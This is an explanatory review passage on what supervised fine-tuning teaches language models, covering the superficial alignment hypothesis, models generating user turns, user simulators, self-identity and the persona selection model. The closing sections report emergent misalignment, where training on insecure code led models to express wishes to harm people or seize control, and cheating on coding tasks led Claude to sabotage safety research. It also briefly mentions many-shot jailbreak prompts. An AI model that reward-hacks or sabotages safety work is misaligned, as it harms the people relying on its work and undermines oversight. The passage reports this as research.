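Response tuning still shows the model a wide range of good replies. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the model needs that range by fine-tuning the same base models on one narrow task at a time. In the poetry data, for example, every instruction asks for a poem with a given title, and every response is a poem. Another dataset, GSM8K, consists of school maths word problems. The table shows how often each narrowly tuned model beat the one given ordinary SFT on LIMA.

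| Training data | Examples | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Maths problems from GSM8K | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Models trained only on poems or programs gave ordinary answers to ordinary questions, though the layout often showed traces of their training data. When asked how the US states got their names, a model trained on recipes answered with a list that began with a hyphen, like the ingredients in its training examples. The maths model tended to end answers to unrelated questions with four hash signs and a number, as GSM8K solutions do. It followed the full GSM8K style only when the request resembled a maths problem.

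The exception was the chess model, which responded to almost everything with a chess game, including the question about the states. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because games begin with one of very few moves. Training can make such an opening so probable that the model produces it whatever the request, then continues the game. Putting examples in a chat format is therefore not enough by itself to produce an assistant.

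The win rates are also well below the 43% that response tuning reached, so showing the model suitable replies does matter. A model fine-tuned for one task may still answer many other kinds of requests, so Hewitt and colleagues advise developers to test it for safety as if it were a general chatbot.

### An assistant from three rules

Even if a base and a chat model agree on most tokens, the necessary changes could be complicated. Hewitt and colleagues compare this with a weak chess program that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves. Working out which of the other moves to change, and how, could still be very hard. They tested how simple the changes can be by writing some by hand, without any training:

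$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

For each possible next token $w$ after the text $x$, this multiplies the base model's probability by one that comes from the rules. $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to one. There are three rules:

- The token that ends the text becomes more probable as the response gets longer. After 100 tokens, its probability relative to the others is about 400 times what it would have been.
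- Fifteen tokens become more or less probable throughout. Markers for lists and headings gain, while words such as "I" and "should", which base models often used to refuse requests by mistake, lose.
- Any token that the response already contains becomes less probable, which discourages repetition.

With these rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons against the model trained with ordinary SFT, about the same as the best result from single-task training. The rules don't depend on what the user asked, so anything relevant in the answers comes from the base model. Removing the rule about ending responses lowered the win rate to 10.4%, a larger drop than removing either of the other rules caused, so much of what the base model lacked was a suitable point to stop.

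The adapted model was still a poor assistant. It lost three quarters of its comparisons, and Hewitt and colleagues thought only one of the three sample answers they printed was really good. They had also adjusted the rules by hand on a separate set of 56 instructions. The experiment shows that a simple change can make a base model usually answer, though not necessarily well.

### What further training adds

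Most of these results depend on which response a person or another model prefers, and the preferred response can be the less accurate one. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) compared two copies of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 problems from GSM8K. On new maths problems, the LIMA version answered 14.7% correctly and the maths version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging the same responses with LIMA's comparison instructions, preferred the LIMA version in 84.4% of cases and the maths version in 0.24%. On questions that required multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model. The win rates of Hewitt and colleagues also come from a language model's judgments, so they are better evidence that a model responds like an assistant than that its answers are correct.

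Raghavendra and colleagues also measured accuracy as the number of fine-tuning examples grew, using base models from the Llama and Mistral families. On maths, coding, multi-step questions and following instructions, performance $P$ approximately followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

With $b = 5$, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Each further gain takes more data, but performance keeps improving beyond a small dataset, unlike LIMA's scores, which levelled off. The law can only hold over a limited range, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

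GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling until the full training set was used. The models picked up the style quickly, which supports part of the original hypothesis, but the continued fall in reasoning errors counts against the idea that style is nearly all that fine-tuning can teach.

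Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from the rest by training only the output layer, the last part of a language model, which turns an internal representation into a score for every possible next token. They trained this layer of the Llama 2 base models to copy the predictions of the chat versions, which had SFT and preference training. The modified models matched the chat models on tests for toxic and unsafe responses. They recovered on average 78% of the chat models' improvement in truthfulness, but only 58% in maths. In one example, a modified model set out a sum step by step in the chat model's style but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

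The same tests suggest that fine-tuning on a small dataset can teach a model to answer requests without reliably teaching it which ones to refuse. Llama 2 7B and 13B gave more toxic and more unsafe responses after fine-tuning on LIMA than before it. Zhou and colleagues had included 13 examples in LIMA that partly or fully refuse a request, and reported that their larger model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts.

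Changes inside the model do not settle the matter either, because the layers that SFT changes most are not necessarily the ones where training helps most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo 2 32B before and after SFT alone and found very similar representations through most of the network, followed by a sharp divergence in the last layers. That pattern looks like a change in how the model expresses itself. In the paper's fine-tuning experiments, however, training only the middle layers gave 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for a standard method that adapts every layer. Training only the top fifth of the layers made results worse.

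Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes SFT as teaching the format and the basis of following instructions. He recalls that many papers after ChatGPT's release offered a small amount of SFT as an approximate substitute for the preference training that follows it, but says later work has repeatedly found preference training and related methods too important to leave out.

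### Measuring the adaptation in bits

Part of this disagreement comes from the wording of the hypothesis, which does not define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these terms with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task:

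$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, and $P$ is a program that can use a model with weights $\theta$. A program that solves school maths problems without a language model would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle ordinary English as well as arithmetic. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many difficult tasks, a short program can reach the target score if it can use a pre-trained model.

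Each program in their experiments is a Python script plus whatever it needs to adapt the model. This may be a prompt, training examples on which the script fine-tunes the model before use, or extra weights. Measuring all of these in bits puts URIAL's prompt and LIMA's dataset on the same scale. Prompts usually gave the best results among very short programs, training examples among medium ones, and extra weights among the longest.

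Without adaptation, three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program, about the size of one ImageNet photograph, raised it to 78.4%. That size applies only to school maths on this model, not to a whole chat assistant. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the best scores required programs slightly larger than 1.25 megabytes.

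The method has several limits:

- No algorithm can compute the true shortest length, so the results are upper bounds, and shorter programs may exist.
- The length leaves out the Python libraries and all the work of finding the program.
- The programs store examples in a form compressed with the model itself, so text that the model already predicts well takes up little space.
- IFEval checks rules such as writing only in lower case or avoiding commas. A version of Olmo 3 7B that started from random weights could reach 26.6%, so a model can satisfy some of these rules without being much of an assistant.

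Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this measure to answer Raghavendra and Lambert, whom they read as claiming that the hypothesis means performance should level off after very little training. Their definition includes a target score, so a model can need little information to reach a good score and far more to reach an excellent one. In their own results, raising the score from 72.2% to 78.4% took about 275 times as many bits, and even their largest programs did not score much higher.

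This accommodates both sets of findings but weakens the original claim. Zhou and colleagues wrote that models learn their capabilities "almost entirely" in pre-training, while the new claim is only that a short program greatly improves a model's performance on many tasks. It sets no limit for what counts as short, which makes it hard to refute. The adaptation would be hard to call superficial for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, because its maths performance levelled off only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself.

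The experiments also make the idea that post-training "unlocks" abilities more precise. The pre-trained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, which included SFT and reinforcement learning, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference, because post-training had already put most of what they would have supplied into the weights. Some of this effect may arise because the post-training data for both Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 included examples drawn from or modelled on these two tests.

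### Chat data before fine-tuning

All of this evidence depends on what was in the base model's pre-training data. If that data included conversations with an assistant, a small amount of fine-tuning may only be reviving what the model learned from them. Hewitt and colleagues noted in 2024 that adding instruction data to pre-training was becoming common and would make their results less surprising. They could not rule it out for Llama 2. They included OLMo-7B-Feb2024 because its developers had not intentionally added any such data to pre-training, and they reached similar conclusions with it.

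The OLMo results are the best evidence here that ordinary text can teach a model to connect requests with replies. The web contains suitable text, such as the questions and answers that LIMA took from Stack Exchange and wikiHow. People had written these for each other, and the answers needed only filtering and light editing to serve as an assistant's replies.

Newer base models are harder to interpret because their developers may add conversations during mid-training, as Laguna's did. A checkpoint from just before SFT may therefore already have been trained extensively on conversations.

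Vergara-Browne and colleagues list how much text two recent models processed at each stage:

| Model | Pre-training | Mid-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 8 trillion tokens | 3.2 trillion tokens | 37.5 billion unique tokens |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion tokens | 150 billion tokens | 45 billion tokens |

These totals do not separate chat and instruction data from other text, but even a tiny share of chat data could matter. If 0.1% of Olmo 3's mid-training tokens came from chat transcripts, that would be 150 million tokens, 200 times as many as in LIMA's whole dataset. Fine-tuning such a model on another 1,000 examples would reveal little about what it had learned from ordinary documents.

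Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran most of their experiments on checkpoints from the end of the first stage, before mid-training. This excludes chat data added in mid-training, but web pages collected since ChatGPT's release can also contain conversations with chatbots. The measurements are still valid estimates of how much more information a particular checkpoint needs, but they do not show whether it got the rest from people's writing or from an assistant's transcripts.

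When a current base model answers politely or stops at the end of its reply, it may have learned to do so from chat transcripts that its developers added before SFT. Comparing the model before and after SFT can therefore underestimate how much the model has learned from chat transcripts in total.

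## What the model learns about turns and about the user

In a chat, the model writes the assistant's messages and a person writes the rest, so ordinary use shows little of what the model has learned about the person's side. Researchers can examine this by letting the model keep generating past the end of its reply, or by giving it a user header and letting it continue.

### Who ends the turn

The model writes the end-of-turn token when its reply is complete. The software then stops generation, waits for the user's next message, and formats the conversation with that message added. The Hugging Face forum post *Why does tokenizer.apply_chat_template() add multiple eos tokens?* includes the template for Llama 3.1 8B. This template takes the role names from the list of messages and adds the next assistant header, so the model never has to predict who speaks next.

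An early fault in a Llama 3 chat model shows what happens when the software doesn't stop generation at the end of the assistant's turn. The model's settings made the software stop only at the end-of-text token. *Update generation_config.json*, a proposed correction, explains that the model ended its replies with the end-of-turn token instead, so generation continued. A user posted some of the output in the discussion thread *Not stopping after first generation*. After the assistant said goodbye and produced the end-of-turn token, the model wrote another assistant header and a second goodbye, then another header and a third. Both new messages began "You too!", as though someone had replied in between.

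In a normal transcript, a user's message follows the assistant's reply, but every header in this output says "assistant", even though the wording suggests two people. By contrast, when Askell and colleagues prompted base models with sample dialogues, the models went on to write the human's reply under the human's label. Those models had learned to predict every part of a text, whereas SFT with a loss mask normally excludes the user header from the loss. We can only guess why the Llama model wrote an assistant header instead. If Meta's training included assistant headers in the loss, for example, the model could have learned to write one after any end-of-turn token. A single posted output is also weak evidence of how often this happens.

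### A request from an empty header

A chat model can also generate the user's turn. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct only the header that opens a user's turn. The model wrote a plausible user request and then ended the turn. Because sampling is random, repeated sampling from the same header produces different requests.

Xu and colleagues did the same with the 70-billion-parameter version and collected 4 million requests in all, along with the models' own answers. Over half of the larger model's requests were for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and maths. The team then fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on data collected this way. On some tests it did about as well as Meta's own chat version, so the requests must have covered a fair range of what people ask.

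The Llama 3 chat models had both SFT and preference training, so this ability may not come from SFT alone. The 8B model must have learned to connect this header with requests after its base model was trained, because the header tokens have weights of zero in the base model.

Other chat models behave similarly. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with its own user header, and the model generated a request for help with a Python error. Another continuation began by working through a maths problem, which reads more like an assistant's reasoning than a user's question.

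### Where the requests come from

If SFT masks the user's messages, the model gets no direct training in writing them. Xu and colleagues note that their method works even on models whose training masked the instructions. They suggest that models keep "an implicit memorization of instruction distributions", but leave this hypothesis for later research.

Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2 13B, a model with public training data, the tokens that open a conversation and a user's turn. They collected a million continuations and searched the 939,000 SFT examples for the closest match to each. They compared texts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One continuation was a multiple-choice question about the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, and the SFT data contained the same question with the same right answer but different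 wrong ones. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the closest matches averaged 0.892 when the model started from the full opening and 0.857 when it started from the start-of-text token alone.

The requests the model writes therefore resemble its training data, sometimes very closely. This doesn't show how the model learned them, because the researchers compared each question together with its answer, and the answer normally counts towards the loss. They also found that an example was more likely to reappear if the pre-training or mid-training data contained similar examples. In those stages, the loss usually covers every token, including the questions.

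Reinforcement learning provides a cleaner case. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a Qwen2.5 base model trained with rewards for its answers to maths problems. The problems were only input. Yet when Barbero and colleagues gave the model the opening of its template, it wrote problems and solved them, and some matched the training set word for word. Many training problems were also more probable under the trained model than under the base model. For some, the probability rose from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. The researchers did not know how training caused the increase.

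Training a model on its answers can thus make the questions more probable too. However, fine-tuning only on maths may make maths problems in general more probable, including ones outside the training set. The measurements cover only problems from the training set, so they do not separate this general effect from memorisation of particular problems.

Two further explanations are plausible but untested. Learning to read requests well may also improve the model's predictions of them, since the same parameters do both. Or the model may have learned to write requests from chat transcripts in mid-training, before the user's text was masked. A direct test would be to train the same base model twice on the same transcripts, once with the user's text masked and once without, and compare the requests each version writes.

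### The user's next message

Unlike an opening request, a follow-up has to fit the conversation before it. When Xu and colleagues added a user header after a finished answer, the model occasionally stopped writing as the user, especially the 8B model. They added a system message to reduce this.

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) systematically studied such follow-ups in 11 openly available chat models: eight sizes of Qwen3.5, two of gpt-oss, and GLM-4.7. Each model answered questions from standard tests. The researchers then added a user header after the answer and let the same model write the next message.

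Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, was given the question, the answer and the new message. It assigned the message one of eight labels and classified it as a genuine follow-up if it reacted to something specific in the conversation. Human annotators who did not see the model's decisions agreed with it on whether a message was a genuine follow-up in 90.5% of cases, and on the exact label in 58.5%.

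The table gives the share of messages with each label across five tests of maths, science and following instructions.

| Content of the message | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the user's earlier message | 78.5% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| Repeats or continues the assistant's answer | 0.0% | 70.2% | 23.0% |
| Plans how to answer | 0.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% |
| Very short fragment | 16.6% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
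| Malformed text | 0.8% | 1.0% | 10.8% |
| New task | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Plausible follow-up | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| Other | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Qwen3.5 column covers 5,612 messages from two of the eight models. The three families fail in different ways, so the weakness probably depends on how each developer trained its models, but the training data are not public.

Skill at the task made little difference to how often the models wrote genuine follow-ups. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy in the Qwen3.5 family rose from 41.6% for the smallest model to 96.8% for the largest, but the share of genuine follow-ups never exceeded 1.0%. The share was higher in a few cases on other tests. For example, the 9-billion-parameter model wrote genuine follow-ups to 13.1% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In one, it asked how the assistant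 had determined a distance that the problem did not state.

All these figures come from greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable next token. Shekkizhar and colleagues also sampled at temperature 1, which picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The share of genuine follow-ups on GSM8K rose from 0% to 22% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.8% to 18% for the largest model, but only to 0.1% for gpt-oss-120b.

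Greedy decoding probably makes the models look worse than they are. Many possible follow-ups split the probability among them, while an exact copy of the question has only one form. Greedy decoding can therefore choose the copy's next token at each step even if the model gives follow-ups a fair amount of probability overall. Still, more than three quarters of the messages that Qwen3.5-27B wrote at temperature 1 were not genuine follow-ups.

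The definition of a genuine follow-up is strict in that it excludes new, unrelated questions, which a real user might well ask after getting a correct answer. This hardly affects the results, since new tasks made up less than 2% of the messages in every family. The judge could also be too generous. It accepted a message in which gpt-oss-120b, still in its private analysis channel, went on working out whether a molecule was chiral (different from its mirror image). The message continues the conversation, but a user wouldn't write it.

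### Incomplete answers and further training

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested whether the models could respond to the answer at all by cutting a quarter of its tokens or 25 tokens, whichever was more, from the end. A reader would notice that such an answer is incomplete. In one case, GLM-4.7 wrote a plan for its own next reply after the full answer, but wrote "Complete your answer." after the shortened one.

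| Genuine follow-ups on GSM8K | Full answer | Shortened answer |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 1.0% | 55.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b can evidently write a suitable user message when the answer gives them an obvious reason to, but the Qwen models mostly repeated the question even then. The models differed similarly on IFBench, an instruction-following test, when a question such as "What do you think?" was added to the end of the answer. The follow-up rate for gpt-oss-120b rose from 1.3% to 25.7%, while 94% of the messages from Qwen3.5-27B stayed exactly the same.

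Shekkizhar and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-2B further on about 5,000 examples of collaborative conversations about hard maths problems. Only the assistant's turns counted towards the loss, but genuine follow-ups still rose from 1% to 48% on IFBench and from 2% to 46% on GPQA Diamond. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.9% to 40.3%, perhaps because the model overfitted to the small dataset. A version trained with reinforcement learning kept its accuracy, but its genuine follow-ups rose less, to 10% on IFBench and 9.1% on GPQA Diamond.

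This is the best evidence so far that training on the assistant's text alone can change how a model writes the user's messages. Each model was responding to its own answers, though, so part of the increase may have come from collaborative training producing answers that invite a response, for instance by ending with a question. The researchers also tested the models on existing conversations, where the assistant's messages were the same before and after training. The share of genuine follow-ups still rose, from 36.7% to 54.4% on one dataset and from 19.4% to 45.2% on another. These gains are smaller than on the other tests but still substantial, so changes in the models' own answers cannot explain the whole increase.

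### Training a model on the user's side

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. They used 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o summarize what the user wanted in each one without giving the details. The models learned to write each user message from this summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special end-of-conversation token after the assistant's last message. The researchers started from Llama base models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and called the trained versions UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b.

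They first measured how well different models predicted real users' messages, using perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = e^{\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the model's average penalty per token on those messages. A model that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity is better. The next table gives the results on PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations.

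| Model | Without the summary | With the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-Base | 89.98 | 40.86 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | 40.25 | 36.29 |
| Llama3.2-1b-Instruct | 35.02 | 20.80 |
| UserLM-1b | 18.58 | 10.33 |
| UserLM-8b | 14.92 | 7.42 |

With the summary, the average penalty per token was about 2.0 for UserLM-8b and 3.6 for Llama3-8b-Instruct. The chat model could therefore still learn a lot about how people write to it. The smaller chat model predicted what users wrote better than the larger one, but the two come from different Llama releases, so size may not be the reason.

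Naous and colleagues also tested whether the models stayed in the user's role. They instructed the chat models to act as a user, with advice such as making occasional typos and not being too wordy. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A model fails if it then answers the question itself. In another test, the assistant suggests a different topic, and the model should stick to the original request. The researchers also measured whether the models ended conversations where the real users had, using F1, which is high only if a model catches most of the real endings and raises few false alarms.

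| Test | UserLM-8b | Llama3-8b-Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't answer its own question | 94.0% | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| Keeps to the original request | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.0% |
| Ends the conversation at the right point (F1, out of 100) | 63.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

GPT-4o, playing a user who needed help, answered its own question more often than not. When the assistant was uncertain, GPT-4o helped it. The chat models also hardly ever ended a conversation correctly. They had been trained to end a turn, which is different from deciding that the user has nothing more to ask.

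Base models were the better starting point for this training. When Naous and colleagues started from Llama3-8b-Instruct instead, the resulting model had a perplexity of 27.25 on PRISM, higher than either of UserLM-8b's figures. A program that detects AI-written text gave its messages an average human-likeness score of 56.5, compared with 80.2 for UserLM-8b and 90.2 for real users. But the model trained from Llama3-8b-Instruct did slightly better on both role tests. The earlier assistant training seems to have interfered with how the model wrote more than with its ability to stay in the user's role. Naous and colleagues conclude that base models are neutral and that developers can train them towards either role.

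UserLM-8b still imitates people imperfectly. When the researchers had it work through maths and coding tasks with GPT-4o, they had to filter out messages that repeated an earlier one word for word. GPT-4o completed 74.6% of the tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers attribute the drop to UserLM-8b being a more realistic user. On the maths tasks, however, UserLM-8b gave only 76.5% of the information needed for a solution, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o, so missing facts may have caused some of the failures.

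A study with 283 participants gives better evidence that the difference matters. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of an assistant in conversations with simulated users. One copy practised with a chat model playing the user, and another with a version of that model that the researchers had fine-tuned on real users' messages. Participants preferred the first copy to the original assistant 51% of the time, which is no clear improvement, and the second copy 58% of the time.

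### One part of the conversation or both

SFT seems to teach the model the assistant's part of a conversation, with the user's messages serving mainly as something to answer. This fits most of the evidence better than the view that SFT teaches the conversation as a whole, so that the model could in principle write either part. A model that had learned both parts equally well would not usually repeat the question when writing as the user, and further training on user messages would improve it less.

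The model can still write the user's part, though weakly, as shown by the requests Llama 3 wrote from an empty header. The perplexity results also suggest that post-training can improve a model's predictions of user text. Without a summary of what the user wanted, Llama3-8b-Instruct had less than half the perplexity of its base model. With the summary, the two models had nearly the same perplexity, so much of this advantage may come from knowing the chat format and the kinds of things people ask a chatbot. Llama3-8b-Instruct also went through Meta's preference training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT.

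A chat model may also have learned more about users than its usual responses show. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this knowledge in the activations of Qwen 3.5 9B, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. They had the model reflect on each of 720 real dialogues twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They used the average difference between the activations at the start of the two reflections as a direction for "user".

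The researchers then had the model write requests to an assistant, without telling it to act as a user, and added this direction to its activations. The requests became shorter and more casual. Their average rating for resemblance to real users' style rose from 1.51 to 3.76 on a 5-point scale starting at 1 when the researchers changed one of the most responsive layers. In a request for help with flat-pack furniture, the unmodified model wrote a long sentence about reviewing the manual, organizing the parts and assembling everything securely, while the modified model wrote that it needed help and asked for guidance.

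The improvement was mostly in style. In simulated maths tutoring, the same change made the model write somewhat more like real students, but it didn't make the model interact with the tutor more like they did. At the strongest setting, 57.2% of its messages expressed doubt, compared with 33.7% of the students' messages. The experiment also doesn't show that SFT taught the model about users. The reflections depended on the model's concept of a user's point of view, much of which it could have learned from people's writing before training on any chat transcripts.

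## How the model comes to speak and describe itself as the assistant

A model can write good assistant replies without describing itself correctly. When Askell and colleagues prompted base models with sample dialogues, the models answered as a polite AI assistant, although they had not been trained for that role. Developers usually use separate examples to teach a model to say that it is an AI assistant with a particular name and developer. Even a model that names itself correctly may mistake a user's words for its own, because recognising its own text is a separate ability.

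### Teaching a model its name

A model cannot learn much about itself from pre-training, because people write most of the text about a model after its release. But its pre-training data may contain a lot about earlier chatbots, including transcripts of their replies. If a user asks the model which company made it, it may well name the developer of a well-known earlier chatbot.

To prevent this, developers add conversations in which a user asks about the model and the reply gives the correct name. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the share of such data used for Beam, an openly available model with 501 billion parameters. The company trained two models from the same checkpoint and then combined them into the final model. One was trained for coding and other work with tools, and the other, the "alignment teacher", for conversation, safety and accuracy. These identity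 examples made up 0.48% of the alignment teacher's SFT examples but only 0.01% of its tokens, so they were much shorter than the average example.

Half of these examples had Beam's default system prompt, and the other half had a generic one that began "You are a helpful assistant". The generic prompt contains no name to copy, so the model can predict "Beam" only from what its parameters store. This matters when an application replaces the default system message. By contrast, OpenAI's recommended system message for gpt-oss supplies the name ChatGPT in every conversation.

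Reflection AI treats identity as an invariant, a rule that no system, developer or user message should override. After SFT, it used reinforcement learning on realistic questions about identity and on adversarial ones that tried to change it, with a language model judging the answers. The company found that how common a behaviour is after SFT helps to predict what reinforcement learning will do to it. Let $\pi$ be the share of responses that show the behaviour, and let $g$ measure how far its reward is above that of the alternatives. The log-odds $L$ of the behaviour then change during training at a rate of about

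$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. For the same $g$, a behaviour found in 1% of responses grows about 25 times more slowly at first than one found in 50%, and a behaviour that never occurs does not grow at all. A few identity examples in SFT may therefore be enough to give reinforcement learning something to reinforce. The company checked this equation against unwanted behaviours, so applying it to identity is an inference.

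### Models that give another model's name

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) uses the term "identity confusion" for a model identifying itself as a different model. In two of its examples, Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese, and GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 when used through OpenAI's API. The GPT-4 case is easy to explain, since text from before its release could describe only the earlier models.

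Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tested 16 more recent models. They expected models to do well when asked directly, so they wrote 12 indirect prompts. In one, the user asks the model to imagine a museum exhibit about itself in 50 years and to complete the label "This creation was developed by". In another, a user who works with many models needs to know which website manages his subscription. If a response avoided the question, they used a second language model to generate up to three follow-ups, each more direct than the last. They started ten conversations with each prompt, but left out three prompts for models that could not process images.

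The table shows how often some of the models directly gave a false identity.

| Model | Conversations with a direct false claim |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 66% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 11% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama-3.3-70B | Near 0% |

Most models that named another developer named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These rates would probably be much lower for a plain "Who are you?", because several prompts invite the model to tell a story or guess. Gemini 3.1 Pro made all the final judgments. Krishna and Jain checked some by hand and found that it did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones.

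A possible cause is distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs. If those outputs include "I am Claude", SFT teaches the new model to write the same words. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) uses false identity claims as one of two measures of distillation, and searches automatically for prompts that elicit them. But a false name is weak evidence that a developer trained on a particular model's outputs, because web pages also contain chatbot transcripts. A correct name is equally weak evidence that the developer did not, because identity training can correct the name and leave in place everything else the model learned from the other model's replies. The false claims fell by 50 percentage points between Kimi-K2.5 and Kimi-K2.6 and by 60 between the two Qwen models, which Krishna and Jain tentatively attribute to better identity training.

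### The persona selection model

A model that names the wrong developer can still be a competent assistant, so its name is only a small part of the character it writes for. Researchers call such a character a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that stay the same across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona if their values are consistent.

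Marks and colleagues call their account of AI assistants the persona selection model. They claim that language models learn in pre-training to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, people who use an AI assistant are mainly interacting with that character. Marks and colleagues do not present the idea as new, and cite several earlier writers.

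On this account, a base model has a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, and each training example is evidence for some of them. If $c$ is a possible character and $D$ is the set of training examples, each with an input $x$ and a reply $y$, the idea amounts to Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid D) \propto P(c) \prod_{(x,y) \in D} P(y \mid x, c)$$

Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to play characters who would probably have given the replies in the training data, and less likely to play others. A range of characters remains, which the conversation can narrow further. Marks and colleagues use this to explain attacks that fill a prompt with examples of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests. On their account, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant agrees to everything.

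The account is consistent with the model learning new skills after pre-training. No character in the pre-training data knows Anthropic's format for calling tools, so the model has to learn it later, as something the Assistant knows. The account also allows for the model breaking character. When a user's whole message was "{prompt}", Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a Python script, apparently because the conversation resembled code with a placeholder in it.

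### Why training on insecure code changes the character

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to respond to simple programming tasks with code that had security flaws. Afterwards, the model's replies in conversations unrelated to code also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general.

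Marks and colleagues explain the result by asking what kind of person would give these replies. A competent and honest programmer would rarely put a security flaw into code requested in good faith, but someone who is malicious, enjoys sabotage or is being sarcastic might. Training on the flawed code makes the model more likely to take on such characters, and they behave badly in other conversations too.

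A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the Assistant is either careful or malicious, and the model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being careful. A careful assistant writes insecure code by mistake 1% of the time, and a malicious one writes it 50% of the time. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, perhaps for a security course, both write it 90% of the time.

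| | Probability of "careful" | Probability of "malicious" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 99% | 1% |
| After one example of insecure code that nobody requested | 66% | 34% |
| After two such examples | 4% | 96% |
| After any number of examples in which the user requested it | 99% | 1% |

The last row shows inoculation prompting, in which developers keep the same insecure code in the training data but change the user's message to ask for it. The model then does not become broadly misaligned. Under the persona selection model, this is because following a request is weak evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same pattern with Claude. Training it to cheat on programming tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, and explicitly asking for the cheating during training prevented this.

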